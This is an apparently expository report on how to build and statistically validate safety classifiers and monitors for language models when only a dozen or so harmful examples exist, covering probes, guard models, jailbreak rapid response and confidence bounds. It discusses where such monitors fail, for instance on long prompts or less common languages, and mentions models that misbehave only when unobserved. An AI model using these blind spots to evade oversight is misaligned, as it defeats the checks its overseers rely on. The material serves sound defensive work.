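# Validating safety classifiers trained on few examples of harmful outputs

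## The classifiers, the data and the claims to be tested

A safety classifier is a model that scores a language model's input, output or internal activations for harm and flags every case whose score exceeds a threshold. Activations are the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The operator can have the system respond to a flag by refusing to answer, passing the case to a slower and better classifier, or queuing it for a human. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such a system for its Claude models, in which a classifier that needs very little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google runs related classifiers on user-facing versions of its Gemini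 model.

Building a safety classifier requires labelled examples of both harmful outputs (positives) and harmless ones (negatives). For a new or rare kind of harm, a developer may have only a dozen confirmed positives but an almost unlimited supply of negatives. The developer must then use the same dozen positives both to train the classifier and to test it. The shortage is most serious for testing. Nobody sees the harmful outputs that a classifier fails to flag, so one with a high miss rate can look just like a good one for a long time.

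### Four ways to build a classifier

A probe is a small classifier that works on the language model's own activations. For the simplest kind, the linear probe, the developer picks one layer, averages its activation vectors over all the tokens of a text into a single vector $\bar{x}$, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score

$$s = \sigma(w^\top \bar{x} + b)$$

comes out near 1 for positives and near 0 for negatives. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model computes the activations anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing to run. On the task of spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Averaging does have a drawback, in that a short harmful passage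 gets diluted in a long text, and they therefore also tried probes that keep only the highest-scoring token or window of tokens.

A fine-tuned guard model is a separate language model whose weights a developer has adjusted on labelled examples so that it outputs verdicts about harm. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, lists Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian among recent guard models and gives their typical size as 7 to 12 billion parameters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, on synthetic examples that follow written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, say that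 ordinary fine-tuning takes thousands of examples per safety rule. They had five, to which they added 100 similar examples from older rules, and they tuned only about 50,000 parameters, placed in front of the input of a 62-billion-parameter model.

Another option is to put the instructions and a few labelled examples into the prompt of a general language model, without changing any weights. This is quick, but Balashankar and colleagues point out that researchers studying prompting usually hand-pick their examples, whereas a safety team has to use the ones that turn up. The prompted classifiers that Kramár and colleagues tested also return only yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust.

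Finally, a nearest-neighbour rule stores the labelled examples and compares each new case with them. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, built one that needs no training at all; to change what it detects, the operator swaps the stored examples. In Ronchetti's account of the method, the bank holds 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. For a new prompt $x$, the rule finds the $k = 13$ stored prompts whose activations lie closest and lets them vote, closer ones counting more:

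$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{i} y_i / d_i}{\sum_{i} 1 / d_i}$$

The sums run over the 13 neighbours, $d_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a rejected prompt and 0 for an allowed one. The full system repeats this at nine layers and combines the results with a second score from a separate text encoder.

The formula also shows why a developer cannot test a classifier on its own training examples. A stored prompt is at distance zero from itself, so its own label outweighs the others in the vote and the rule always appears to classify it correctly. The other three designs have the same problem, though less obviously.

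Operators often combine designs. Kramár and colleagues put a probe in front of a prompted model and consulted the prompted model only when the probe's score fell between two thresholds. That happened in under 10% of cases, and the pair still missed fewer attacks than the prompted model alone. The pair has its own error rates, so testing only the probe does not show how well the pair will perform.

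### Why confirmed harm is scarce

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give two reasons why a developer might have thousands of examples of good behaviour and only one to three verified examples of a model acting against its users' intent. Training may have worked, or the model may still misbehave, but only rarely or when it believes that nobody will catch it. They want to prepare for the second possibility. Balashankar and colleagues considered a more everyday cause, in which a news event, a new slur or a new attack pattern creates a new category of harm. The first examples are a chance selection from user interactions or from red-teaming (staged attacks by testers).

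Content moderation developers have long complained that harmful examples are scarce. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) needed active learning to capture rare events. In active learning, the developer repeatedly selects the most informative cases from incoming data for labelling. More recent monitoring of AI agents shows how extreme the imbalance can get. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them from deliberate red-teaming. The absence of top-level alerts could mean that the behaviour never occurred or that the monitor missed it.

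Harmless examples, by contrast, come free with ordinary traffic. (Mostly harmless, at least. Nobody reads millions of conversations to check, and a few unlabelled positives may sit among them.)

Positives are scarce, and the classifier cannot learn from any that the developer holds out for testing. Medical statisticians face the same trade-off with clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of some outcome. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) advises against randomly splitting a small dataset, since the split leaves too few cases to build a reliable model and too few to evaluate it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb that testing on new patients requires at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome class. A developer with a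 dozen positives has only about a tenth of that number, even if all of them are used for testing.

Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore set no positives aside for tuning the probes' settings in their main results. They only simulated scarcity, on tasks (spam and dishonest answers) with more positives available, so they could still measure performance on a test set that was half positives. A developer who has only twelve positives would have no extra ones for such a test set.

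The usual compromise is cross-validation. The developer divides the data into groups, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. Every positive is then used for both training and testing, but no model is tested on examples it trained on. The drawback is that the tested models are temporary, and each is trained on slightly less data than the deployed classifier.

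### An invented example

The later calculations use an example with invented numbers. A developer has 12 confirmed harmful outputs and 2,000 harmless ones, and trains a probe as follows.

| | Outputs | Independent sources | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12 | 4 incidents, 3 outputs each | training |
| Harmless | 500 | 100 conversations, 5 outputs each | training |
| Harmless | 1,500 | 300 conversations, 5 outputs each | held out |

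An incident is one independent source of harmful examples, such as one conversation or one attack. The three outputs of an incident probably share a topic, a style and an attacker, so the 12 positives carry less information than 12 unrelated ones would, perhaps not much more than four unrelated ones. If the developer cross-validates by leaving out one output at a time, the other two from the same incident stay in the training data, and the classifier can recognize the held-out output by its similarity to them. Leaving out one whole incident at a time avoids this, but each round then trains on only nine positives and tests on three.

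The probe's performance on its 512 training outputs is no evidence that it can detect harmful outputs. In the two models that Ronchetti tested, an activation vector has 2,560 entries. A linear probe with that many weights can separate 512 points perfectly however they are labeled, even at random, barring exact coincidences among the points.

### Error rates, thresholds and AUROC

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share it fails to flag, so the two add up to one. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but eventually lowers recall too.

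The estimate of recall depends only on the positives, and the estimate of the false-alarm rate only on the negatives. In the invented example, the 300 held-out harmless conversations are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate fairly well, but they provide no information about recall, and adding a million more would not change that.

Developers choose thresholds in different ways. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of both error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic, which requires positive examples. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold so that the system refuses 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. Their method needs no positive examples, so it is attractive when they are scarce, but it does not control recall.

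Two sources describe the false-alarm rate differently. Anthropic gives 0.05% as its newer system's refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues describe 0.05% as the share of production traffic that the system flagged in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. The descriptions agree only if nearly all of that traffic was harmless, which is plausible but still an assumption.

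AUROC summarises a classifier's performance without reference to any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Suppose every harmful output scores above 98% of the harmless ones and below the other 2%. The AUROC is 0.98, but at a threshold that allows a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier flags no harmful outputs. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore report recall at a 1% false-alarm rate alongside AUROC.

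These numbers all describe the cases in the test. Whether they carry over to future cases depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the future cases could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. The calibration cases are labelled cases that the developer keeps out of training and uses to set the threshold. In practice, exchangeability means that future cases don't differ systematically from calibration cases in how they arose. Three outputs from one attack are not exchangeable with an output from a new attack, because the three resemble each other more than they resemble the output from the new attack. Whole incidents may still be exchangeable with one another.

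Distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to build a classifier and the cases it is later applied to, breaks the assumption. The difference can be as simple as prompt length. When Ronchetti filled the nearest-neighbour bank with prompts of at most 256 tokens, the AUROC of the activation score on one model was 0.777 for new prompts of that length and 0.587 for prompts of more than 1,000 tokens.

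### What "validated" can mean

Collins and colleagues call "validation" an ill-defined term that people use inconsistently and can mistake for approval. Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can truly validate a prediction model, because populations and measurements differ between places and change over time. For a safety classifier, "validation" may cover at least four claims, and a classifier can satisfy one but fail another.

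The weakest claim is that the classifier's scores track the labels better than chance would allow. The developer can test this with label permutation, which means retraining many times on shuffled labels and counting how often the result is as good as with the real ones. Learning curves, which plot performance against the number of positives in training, also provide evidence. But a classifier can beat chance by learning a pattern other than the intended one. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. Its AUROC fell to 0.52 after researchers matched fracture and non-fracture cases on patient variables and on hospital variables such as the scanner model, so much of what it had learned was about patients and scanners. *False Sense of Security* (2025) similarly argues that probes for malicious inputs pick up superficial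 patterns instead of harmfulness itself.

A stronger claim is that the error rate on similar cases is below a stated bound. Confidence bounds and thresholds with a statistical guarantee address this claim. Of the four claims, only this one suits the word "certify", which here means to state a probability bound together with its assumptions. For example, one might certify with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below some figure, provided that future harmful outputs are exchangeable with the test cases. The 95% means that the procedure would produce a false bound in at most 5% of repetitions. If the outputs are not exchangeable with the test cases, the guarantee does not hold, even if the calculation is correct.

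A developer can test the claim that the classifier keeps working on new sources by holding out whole incidents, bringing in examples from elsewhere, or altering the wording of known ones. Applicability-domain checks, which come from chemistry, try to identify the inputs for which a model's predictions have a stated reliability. A good result on one new source is weak evidence that the classifier will work on others. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of COVID-19 mortality that researchers tested on 24 patient cohorts in 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the plausible range for the next cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. In the invented example, the developer has only four incidents from which to estimate how much performance varies between sources.

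The claim that matters most to an operator is that the classifier works as an alarm in use, with real traffic, reviewers who have limited time, and people who adapt to it. Only audits under operating conditions test this directly, for instance by planting known harmful cases or by comparing alerts with what people report independently. OpenAI made such a comparison and, according to IT Brief UK, said that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging for the kinds of misbehaviour employees notice, but the comparison would not show cases that both the employees and the monitor missed.

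## Experiments with few harmful training examples

To draw a learning curve, a researcher sets aside part of a large labelled dataset for testing, trains a classifier on only a few of the remaining positives, and repeats this with different numbers of positives and different random draws.

Between 2023 and 2026, the smallest number of harmful training examples with which researchers reported good results fell from 40 to one. That number means little by itself, because in all of these experiments the classifier got most of what it needed from other sources, such as a language model's general training, labels for older kinds of harm, or extra examples written by a second model.

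### From 80 examples to five

In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) used prompt-tuning, which Balashankar and colleagues later adopted. Prompt-tuning trains only a few artificial token vectors placed in front of every input. For Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, ten such vectors contain 81,920 trainable numbers. The researchers trained on 10 to 2,000 examples, half of them positive, and averaged their results over three random draws.

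In their best-known result, PaLM reached an F1 score of 0.77 with 80 examples on one of their test sets. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.) Crowdworkers had written the test sentences, trying to make them offensive but have an existing classifier rate them as safe. The earlier record was 0.67, set by BERT, an older model fine-tuned on 24,000 examples. With 2,000 examples, PaLM reached 0.91.

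The result depended heavily on the model. T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, scored 0.18 on the same task with 80 examples and 0.91 with 2,000. The result also depended on the task. PaLM's AUROC with 80 examples ranged from 0.63 to 0.84 across seven kinds of unhealthy comment on a news site, and for four of the seven it was at least as high as that of a BERT model trained on the full corpus.

The figure of 80 also leaves out some labels. In two of their three domains, Mozes and colleagues used another 500 labelled examples to decide which training checkpoint to keep. Each kind of unhealthy comment made up less than 10% of the news-site data, so finding 40 positives by labelling random comments would take more than 400 labels on average.

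Balashankar and colleagues tested their mix of five new examples and 100 similar ones from older rules by training a base classifier on four of five rules and treating the fifth as new. They repeated this for each rule. On toxic Wikipedia comments, the base classifier's AUROC on the unseen rule ranged from 0.69 to 0.78. With the five new examples and the 100 borrowed ones, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 for either of the two better similarity measures, one of which compared only which words the texts shared.

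The borrowed examples had to be similar to help much. On a second task, classifying moral judgements into five classes, adding 100 randomly chosen older examples barely raised the F1 score for the rule about care and harm (31.5%, against 31.0% for the base classifier), while adding 100 similar ones raised it to 38.4%. Balashankar and colleagues state that no method improved on the base classifier with five examples alone, but their toxicity results contradict this. Prompt-tuning on just five examples raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.80 for general toxicity and from 0.71 to 0.76 for threats, though the borrowed examples helped more.

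The method needs older rules that resemble the new one. In the toxicity data, the labels "toxic" and "obscene" have a correlation of 0.68. The researchers also found gains for rules less correlated with the others, but all five rules concern abusive comments on one website. A bank of older examples would have no rules that similar to a new rule against AI agents hiding their mistakes.

### Probes with one to ten positives

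Tyagi and Heimersheim asked whether a developer with very few positives should train on all the available negatives or only on an equal number. They compared 13 probes from four families: linear, attention, cosine-similarity and sparse-autoencoder probes. Unlike linear probes, attention probes learn how much weight to give each token. Cosine-similarity probes compare a text's activations with the mean of the positives and the mean of the negatives, and need no fitting beyond computing those means. Sparse-autoencoder probes use a separately trained network that converts activations into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. These probes keep the 1,024 features that differ most between the two classes. Every family except the attention probe came in four versions, each with a different way of combining the tokens' activations into one vector.

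In the first task, the researchers used probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B to detect spam in the Enron email collection. In the second, they used MASK, an honesty benchmark, with Llama 3.3 70B. MASK uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, and then puts the model under pressure to give a false answer. In both tasks, the researchers kept only cases in which the language model knew the right answer, to test whether a probe can find a concept that the model has.

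The experiments varied the number of positive examples. For each number, each probe was trained twice, once with an equal number of negatives and once with all of them (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table gives the average change from using all the negatives instead of an equal number, for the five probes with the highest AUROC. The SMS rows are for probes trained on emails and tested on text messages.

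| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron email | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

A simplified calculation helps to explain why the AUROC gain is largest when positives are fewest. Suppose that a probe just takes the difference between the mean activation of $n_+$ positives and that of $n_-$ negatives. If the examples are independent and both classes have variance $\sigma^2$ along some direction, the sampling variance of the difference along that direction is

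$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right).$$

With five positives and five negatives, the variance of the difference between the class means is $0.4\,\sigma^2$. Increasing the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to about $0.2\,\sigma^2$. With 100 positives, increasing the negatives from 100 to 1,750 also roughly halves the variance, from $0.02\,\sigma^2$ to $0.011\,\sigma^2$, but there is little error left to remove. This is only a rough guide, because trained probes do more than subtract means.

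The variance in the formula stays above $\sigma^2/n_+$ however many negatives the developer adds. This lower bound is higher if the positives are positively correlated. If the three outputs of each incident in the invented example have correlation $\rho$, the bound becomes $\sigma^2(1+2\rho)/12$, which rises from $\sigma^2/12$ for unrelated outputs to $\sigma^2/4$ for near-copies. A developer who uses a published learning curve to predict performance with these 12 positives may therefore get a result closer to the curve's value at four.

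The benefit mostly disappeared on text messages, and recall got worse. The additional negatives may have taught the probes what ordinary email looks like, which would help little with text messages, but Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test this and call the result inconclusive. Not every probe benefited on email either. Attention probes had a lower AUROC with all the negatives, while the balanced versions often had high recall.

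In a further experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, probes on larger models often needed fewer positives. The trend was clearest with one to ten positives but had exceptions. On text messages, for instance, some probes did better on the 1.7-billion-parameter model than on the 4-billion-parameter one. The gap between T5 XXL and PaLM in the earlier work is consistent with this trend, although those two models differ in more than size.

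### Nearest-neighbour guards

According to Ronchetti, the nearest-neighbour guard of Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan uses its 100 stored prompts to scale activations as well as to vote. At each of its nine layers, the guard first computes the mean and standard deviation of every activation entry over the 100 prompts. It uses these to put all entries on a common scale, and then scales every vector to length one.

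Next it works out how much to trust each layer. For layer $\ell$ it divides the squared distance between the two class means by the spread within the classes, which gives a ratio $J_\ell$. The layer's weight is

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{J_\ell}}{\sum_m e^{J_m}},$$

so layers that separate the stored prompts well count more. The guard then adds up the votes from the nine layers using these weights.

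On short prompts with harmful content, the full system reached an AUROC of 0.810 on one model and 0.746 on another. With a bank of the same size, it reached 0.995 and 0.992 on short texts in a different task, detecting answers that a source passage does not support. The number of examples alone therefore predicts performance poorly, even when the method stays the same.

The settings of this method would soon cause problems for a developer with the 12 positives of the invented example. Suppose a new attack resembles one of the four incidents, so only three stored positives are close to it. If the other ten of the 13 neighbours are harmless outputs at about the same distance, the score is $3/13 \approx 0.23$. If the three positives are twice as close as the rest, the score rises to 0.375, which is still below one half. A lower threshold or fewer neighbours would fix this case, but the developer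 would need positives to choose either setting well.

### Writing more positives with a language model

If real positive examples are scarce, a developer can ask a language model to write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o mini their one to ten real spam emails and had it write new ones in batches of up to five, rejecting any batch that contained an exact duplicate. For the five best probes, using generated emails to expand the set to twice its original size worked best. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Threefold expansion was best on average across all 13 probes, according to a figure caption in the paper, but the exact factor probably matters little.

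Performance generally got worse at 10 and 20 times the original size, especially when the researchers had started with very few emails. They suspect the probes were learning the generator's style, and they found some of the synthetic emails highly similar when they read them. Performance dropped most for cosine-similarity probes, which makes sense because 95% of the "mean positive" is synthetic after a twentyfold expansion. The sparse-autoencoder probes, however, kept improving.

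*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports very different results with large expansions. It considers a defender who has just discovered a new jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer requests that it should refuse. The defender sees one successful example of each of six techniques. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then writes up to 1,000 variants per technique, and the defender uses them to update a guard that screens inputs.

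Fine-tuning the guard model, Llama Guard 2, was the best of five defences. Averaged over three protected models, it cut the success rate of the six techniques by a factor of more than 240, and the success rate of altered versions the guard had not seen by a factor of more than 15. The researchers set the guard's threshold to keep the system's original refusal rate, so the improvement did not come from blocking more of everything.

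Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the researchers trained on copies of the single real example, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when they trained on a dataset of the same size containing the full 1,000 variants. Two simpler defences, text-matching rules and a classifier on text embeddings, improved by only about half.

Nobody has run an experiment that would explain why a 1,000-fold expansion helped Llama Guard 2 while a 20-fold one hurt the spam probes. One likely reason is that Peng and colleagues had their generator apply the same technique to many different harmful requests, which supplied variety, whereas GPT-4o mini had only the existing emails and an instruction to be diverse. The starting points also differed, since Llama Guard 2 could already recognise many kinds of harm and the probes were trained from scratch.

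This approach may not be available for some harms. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that if only a misaligned model could write convincing examples of its own misbehaviour, its developers could not easily check the examples' quality. The defender in *Rapid Response* must also notice the first successful attack, which the experiment assumes a later review will find.

Synthetic positives also complicate testing. Variants of a real output belong to the same incident as the original, so a developer who holds out an incident has to hold out its variants too. Otherwise the classifier trains on paraphrases of its own test cases. If the developer generates 200 variants of 12 outputs from four incidents, the variants can only show how the classifier handles outputs that resemble those incidents, so they don't count as 200 more test cases.

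### When only the threshold is missing

The smallest number of examples comes from a study in which the classifier was almost complete beforehand. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, wanted to know why language models often answer harmful requests in languages such as Amharic or Khmer that they would refuse in English. They took prompts in ten languages that are common on the web and computed the mean activations $\mu_H$ of harmful prompts and $\mu_N$ of harmless ones. The normalised difference between the two is a harmfulness direction, and the score of a new prompt with activation vector $h(x)$ is its projection onto that direction:

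$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)^\top v.$$

The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in languages not used to compute it, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most. But harmful prompts in the less common languages scored lower on average, so a threshold that works for English can miss them even though the direction ranks prompts well.

Aziz and colleagues adjusted the threshold using a few examples from the new language. One or two examples per class often improved the F1 score on held-out prompts. Computing a new direction from scratch with the same examples usually worked less well, as one would expect, since a direction consists of thousands of numbers and a threshold is only one.

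To check that the benefit did not come from the threshold alone, they also ran a control that used a random direction with a threshold set on the same examples. A classifier built on ten harmfulness directions beat this control on all three language models, at every number of examples from one per class upwards. The comparison slightly favors the classifier because it had ten dimensions and the control had only one, so ten random directions would have been a stricter control.

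Results were weakest for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used their classifier to decide when to push the model towards refusing, and measured the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. In six less common languages, this difference was 26.6 percentage points without any intervention. It fell to 19.0 with a classifier fitted only on the common languages, and rose to 41.5 with 32 examples per class from the new language. A few examples can therefore also fix a classifier that would otherwise make refusals less selective, but for Llama this took 32 per class.

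The main experiments changed the language of the prompts but not the kinds of harm, because the prompts were machine translations of the same English collections. A developer facing a new kind of harm cannot assume that an existing direction will separate it from harmless text, and if it doesn't, no threshold will help.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes a classifier based on how a probe's score changes over a model's reasoning. The classifier's AUROC on a separate safety dataset rose steeply up to a few thousand training examples, then levelled off. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *HarmMetric Eval* that 300 examples were enough to fine-tune a model to judge whether outputs are harmful, and that this model outperformed existing judges on the researchers' own benchmark and on part of another.

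### From published learning curves to one classifier

All these researchers could measure how well their classifiers worked because they had many labelled positives left over. Aziz and colleagues tested on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. If they had had only one of each, and the harmful prompt had scored higher, every threshold between the two scores would have classified both correctly, so they couldn't have told a good threshold from a bad one. The experiments show that classifiers trained on a handful of positives can work, but not whether a particular one does.

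The published figures are averages over several random draws of training examples, but a developer gets only one draw. An average AUROC of 0.90 over ten draws could mean nine classifiers at 0.95 and one at 0.45. For prompt-tuning on five examples of general toxicity, Balashankar and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.03 over five draws. This implies a standard deviation of roughly $0.03 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 0.07$, so a typical developer might have ended up anywhere from 0.73 to 0.87 without knowing where. They found that their own method, with the borrowed examples, was much less sensitive to the choice of the five.

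Some choices behind the good results also relied on labels that a developer would not have. Tyagi and Heimersheim picked their five best probes by AUROC, and for Gemma they used the layer that earlier researchers had found to work best. A developer with three positive examples can't reliably tell which five of 13 probes are best for a new harm. The averages in the table are differences between two ways of training, so a probe can improve by 0.05 and still be poor.

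The labels in the test sets are also sometimes uncertain. Peng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Yang and colleagues found that such judges tend to overrate replies that agree to a harmful request but provide nothing useful. This bias probably affects the absolute success rates more than the comparison between defences, since the same judge scored all of them.

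Results on spam and honesty may not carry over to other harmful outputs. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe spam as a simple concept for modern language models, and they removed the cases that the model got wrong. Success on spam is decent evidence that extra negatives help when the language model already represents the concept clearly, but much weaker evidence about a subtle form of sabotage that nobody has seen yet, where the model may have no clear concept for a probe to find. Honesty is closer to the intended use, but the dishonesty in MASK comes from prompts that openly push the model to give a false answer. A model that deceives on its own initiative might have different internal representations.

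The experiments are most useful for deciding how to build a classifier. A developer with few positives has good reason to try training on all the negatives, borrowing similar examples from older harms, and adding a modest number of synthetic positives. To get evidence about the finished classifier, the developer can plot a small learning curve from the available incidents. In the invented example, this means holding out one of the four incidents and training on one, two or all three of the others. Each held-out incident allows seven such combinations. That makes 28 training runs in total, which is practical because probes take little compute to train.

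If recall on the held-out incident keeps rising as the developer adds incidents, finding more of them is probably worth the effort. A flat curve may mean either that the classifier has learned all it can or that the incidents have so little in common that training on some doesn't help it detect the others. Every point on the curve also uses the same 12 test outputs, and a single unusual incident accounts for a quarter of each result. Suppose the developer trains the classifier on three incidents at a time and tests it on the fourth. If it flags every output from three of the held-out incidents and none from the other, its measured recall is 75%, and the developer cannot tell from the curve whether the missed incident was a rare oddity or the first example of a common type.

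## Confidence bounds and guaranteed thresholds from small samples

A classifier that flags every positive in a small test may still miss a large share of future ones. A confidence bound sets an upper limit on that share. For a chosen confidence level, the limit depends only on how many independent positives the test contains and how many the classifier misses, so a developer can calculate in advance the lowest limit that a given number of positives could support.

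### What twelve positives could prove

Suppose a developer tests a finished classifier with true recall $p$ on $n$ independent positives not used to build it. The probability that it flags all of them is $p^n$. With a recall of 50%, for example, it would flag four out of four in one test out of 16.

To get a 95% lower bound after a perfect score, the developer rules out every value of $p$ at which a perfect score would have had a probability below 5%. The smallest remaining value satisfies $p^n = 0.05$, so the bound is

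$$p_L = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

In the invented example, the developer trained on all 12 positives and has none left for testing. Even if the classifier had been trained on other data and had flagged all 12 in a held-out test, the 95% lower confidence bound on its recall would be only $0.05^{1/12}$, or 77.9%, assuming the outputs were independent. But the 12 outputs come from only four incidents, and with $n = 4$ the bound is 47.3%.

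The lower figure is the safe one because the classifier cannot be more likely to flag all three outputs of an incident than to flag any particular one of them. A perfect score on four independent incidents therefore has a probability of at most $p^4$, however closely the outputs within an incident resemble each other. The 77.9% holds only if the outputs within each incident are unrelated, which is unlikely. The right bound may lie between the two figures. With a correlation of 0.5 within incidents, for example, the variance formula in the previous section makes 12 outputs worth about six unrelated ones, which would give 60.7%. However, four incidents are too few to estimate the correlation, so 60.7% is a guess rather than a guaranteed bound.

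If the classifier misses some cases, the developer needs the more general Clopper–Pearson bound. For $k$ misses among $n$ positives, the upper bound is the miss rate $q$ at which a classifier would have only a 5% chance of missing $k$ or fewer. With no misses, this reduces to the formula above. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound for a type of prompted classifier discussed below.

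| Held-out positives | Missed | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 12 independent outputs | 0 | 77.9% |
| 12 independent outputs | 1 | 66.1% |
| 4 independent incidents | 0 | 47.3% |
| 4 independent incidents | 1 | 24.9% |

To certify a recall of 90%, the developer would need 29 independent positives with no misses. If the developer trained on two of the four incidents and tested on the other two, a perfect score would show only that recall is at least 22.4%. With one held-out incident, the lower bound would be 5%.

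### Why cross-validation does not give a binomial sample

Putting a cross-validation result into the same formula does not give a valid bound for the deployed classifier. For example, if the developer leaves out one incident at a time and the four temporary classifiers between them flag all 12 outputs, the bound of 47.3% still does not apply to the deployed classifier.

The formula assumes one fixed classifier and independent results. In cross-validation, a different classifier is tested on each incident, and the developer will deploy none of the four. The results are also not independent, because any two of the classifiers share two of their three training incidents. An unusual incident can worsen all four results, because the classifier trained without it may miss it, and the three trained on it may do worse on the other incidents.

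*Genomic approaches in the management and treatment of breast cancer* explains the same problem for classifiers that use gene activity. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out a single case in each round, gives a nearly unbiased estimate of the error rate of the procedure that builds the classifiers, but not of a specific classifier's error rate. A nearly unbiased estimate is about right on average over many datasets, but it can be far off on any one small dataset.

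*Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* shows how unreliable error estimates from small samples can be, using data on the tumours of 295 breast cancer patients. In each of 10,000 runs, researchers trained a classifier on 50 randomly chosen patients to separate good from poor prognosis, and estimated its error by leave-one-out cross-validation. They then measured its error on the other 245 patients. The estimates varied widely and had almost no relation to the measured errors, so an unusually good cross-validation result in this experiment gave little reason to think that the classifier was unusually good.

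Developers often report the spread of results across cross-validation rounds as a measure of uncertainty. According to *Validating the validation*, simulations by Varoquaux showed that the standard error calculated this way considerably understates the real error. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* estimates the real error at about ten percentage points in either direction with around 100 samples. Many of the accuracy differences between the diagnostic models in that review are smaller than this.

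Cross-validation can also be too optimistic. The usual cause is that the developer uses the test cases to make some choice about the classifier, such as which features or settings to keep. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* examined this with pure noise, on which no classifier can really beat chance. Methods that mixed training and test data in this way still produced results better than chance. Nested cross-validation, which makes all such choices in an inner loop that never touches the held-out cases, stayed at chance level for every sample size, and so did a plain split into training and test data. For a probe, this means choosing the layer, the type of probe and the threshold again in every round, without the held-out incident. (Retraining on shuffled labels can reveal a leak of this kind.)

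Chemists have argued for years about whether cross-validation or a separate test set is better. *Selection of optimal validation methods for quantitative structure–activity relationships and applicability domain* (2023) cites a meta-analysis of 28 studies of molecular classifiers, in which cross-validation overestimated performance in most cases. Its own reanalyses of older data gave conflicting results. External test results were the most reliable measure for one set of 30 models. But for a different set of 304 compounds, split at random 20 times, the held-out results ranked the splits about as well as random numbers would. Small test sets are noisy too, and the paper advises against treating the result of a single split as the truth.

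With four incidents, cross-validation is still the best way to compare methods of building a classifier, and it gives a reasonable rough estimate of recall, but the developer should not attach a binomial bound to that estimate.

### A threshold with a limited miss rate

So far, the threshold was fixed and the developer wanted to know the miss rate. It is also possible to start with a tolerable miss rate and choose the threshold to meet it. The simplest version has three steps:

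1. Keep $n$ positives out of training, as a calibration set.
2. Score them with the finished classifier.
3. Put the threshold just below the lowest of the $n$ scores, so that the classifier flags all of them.

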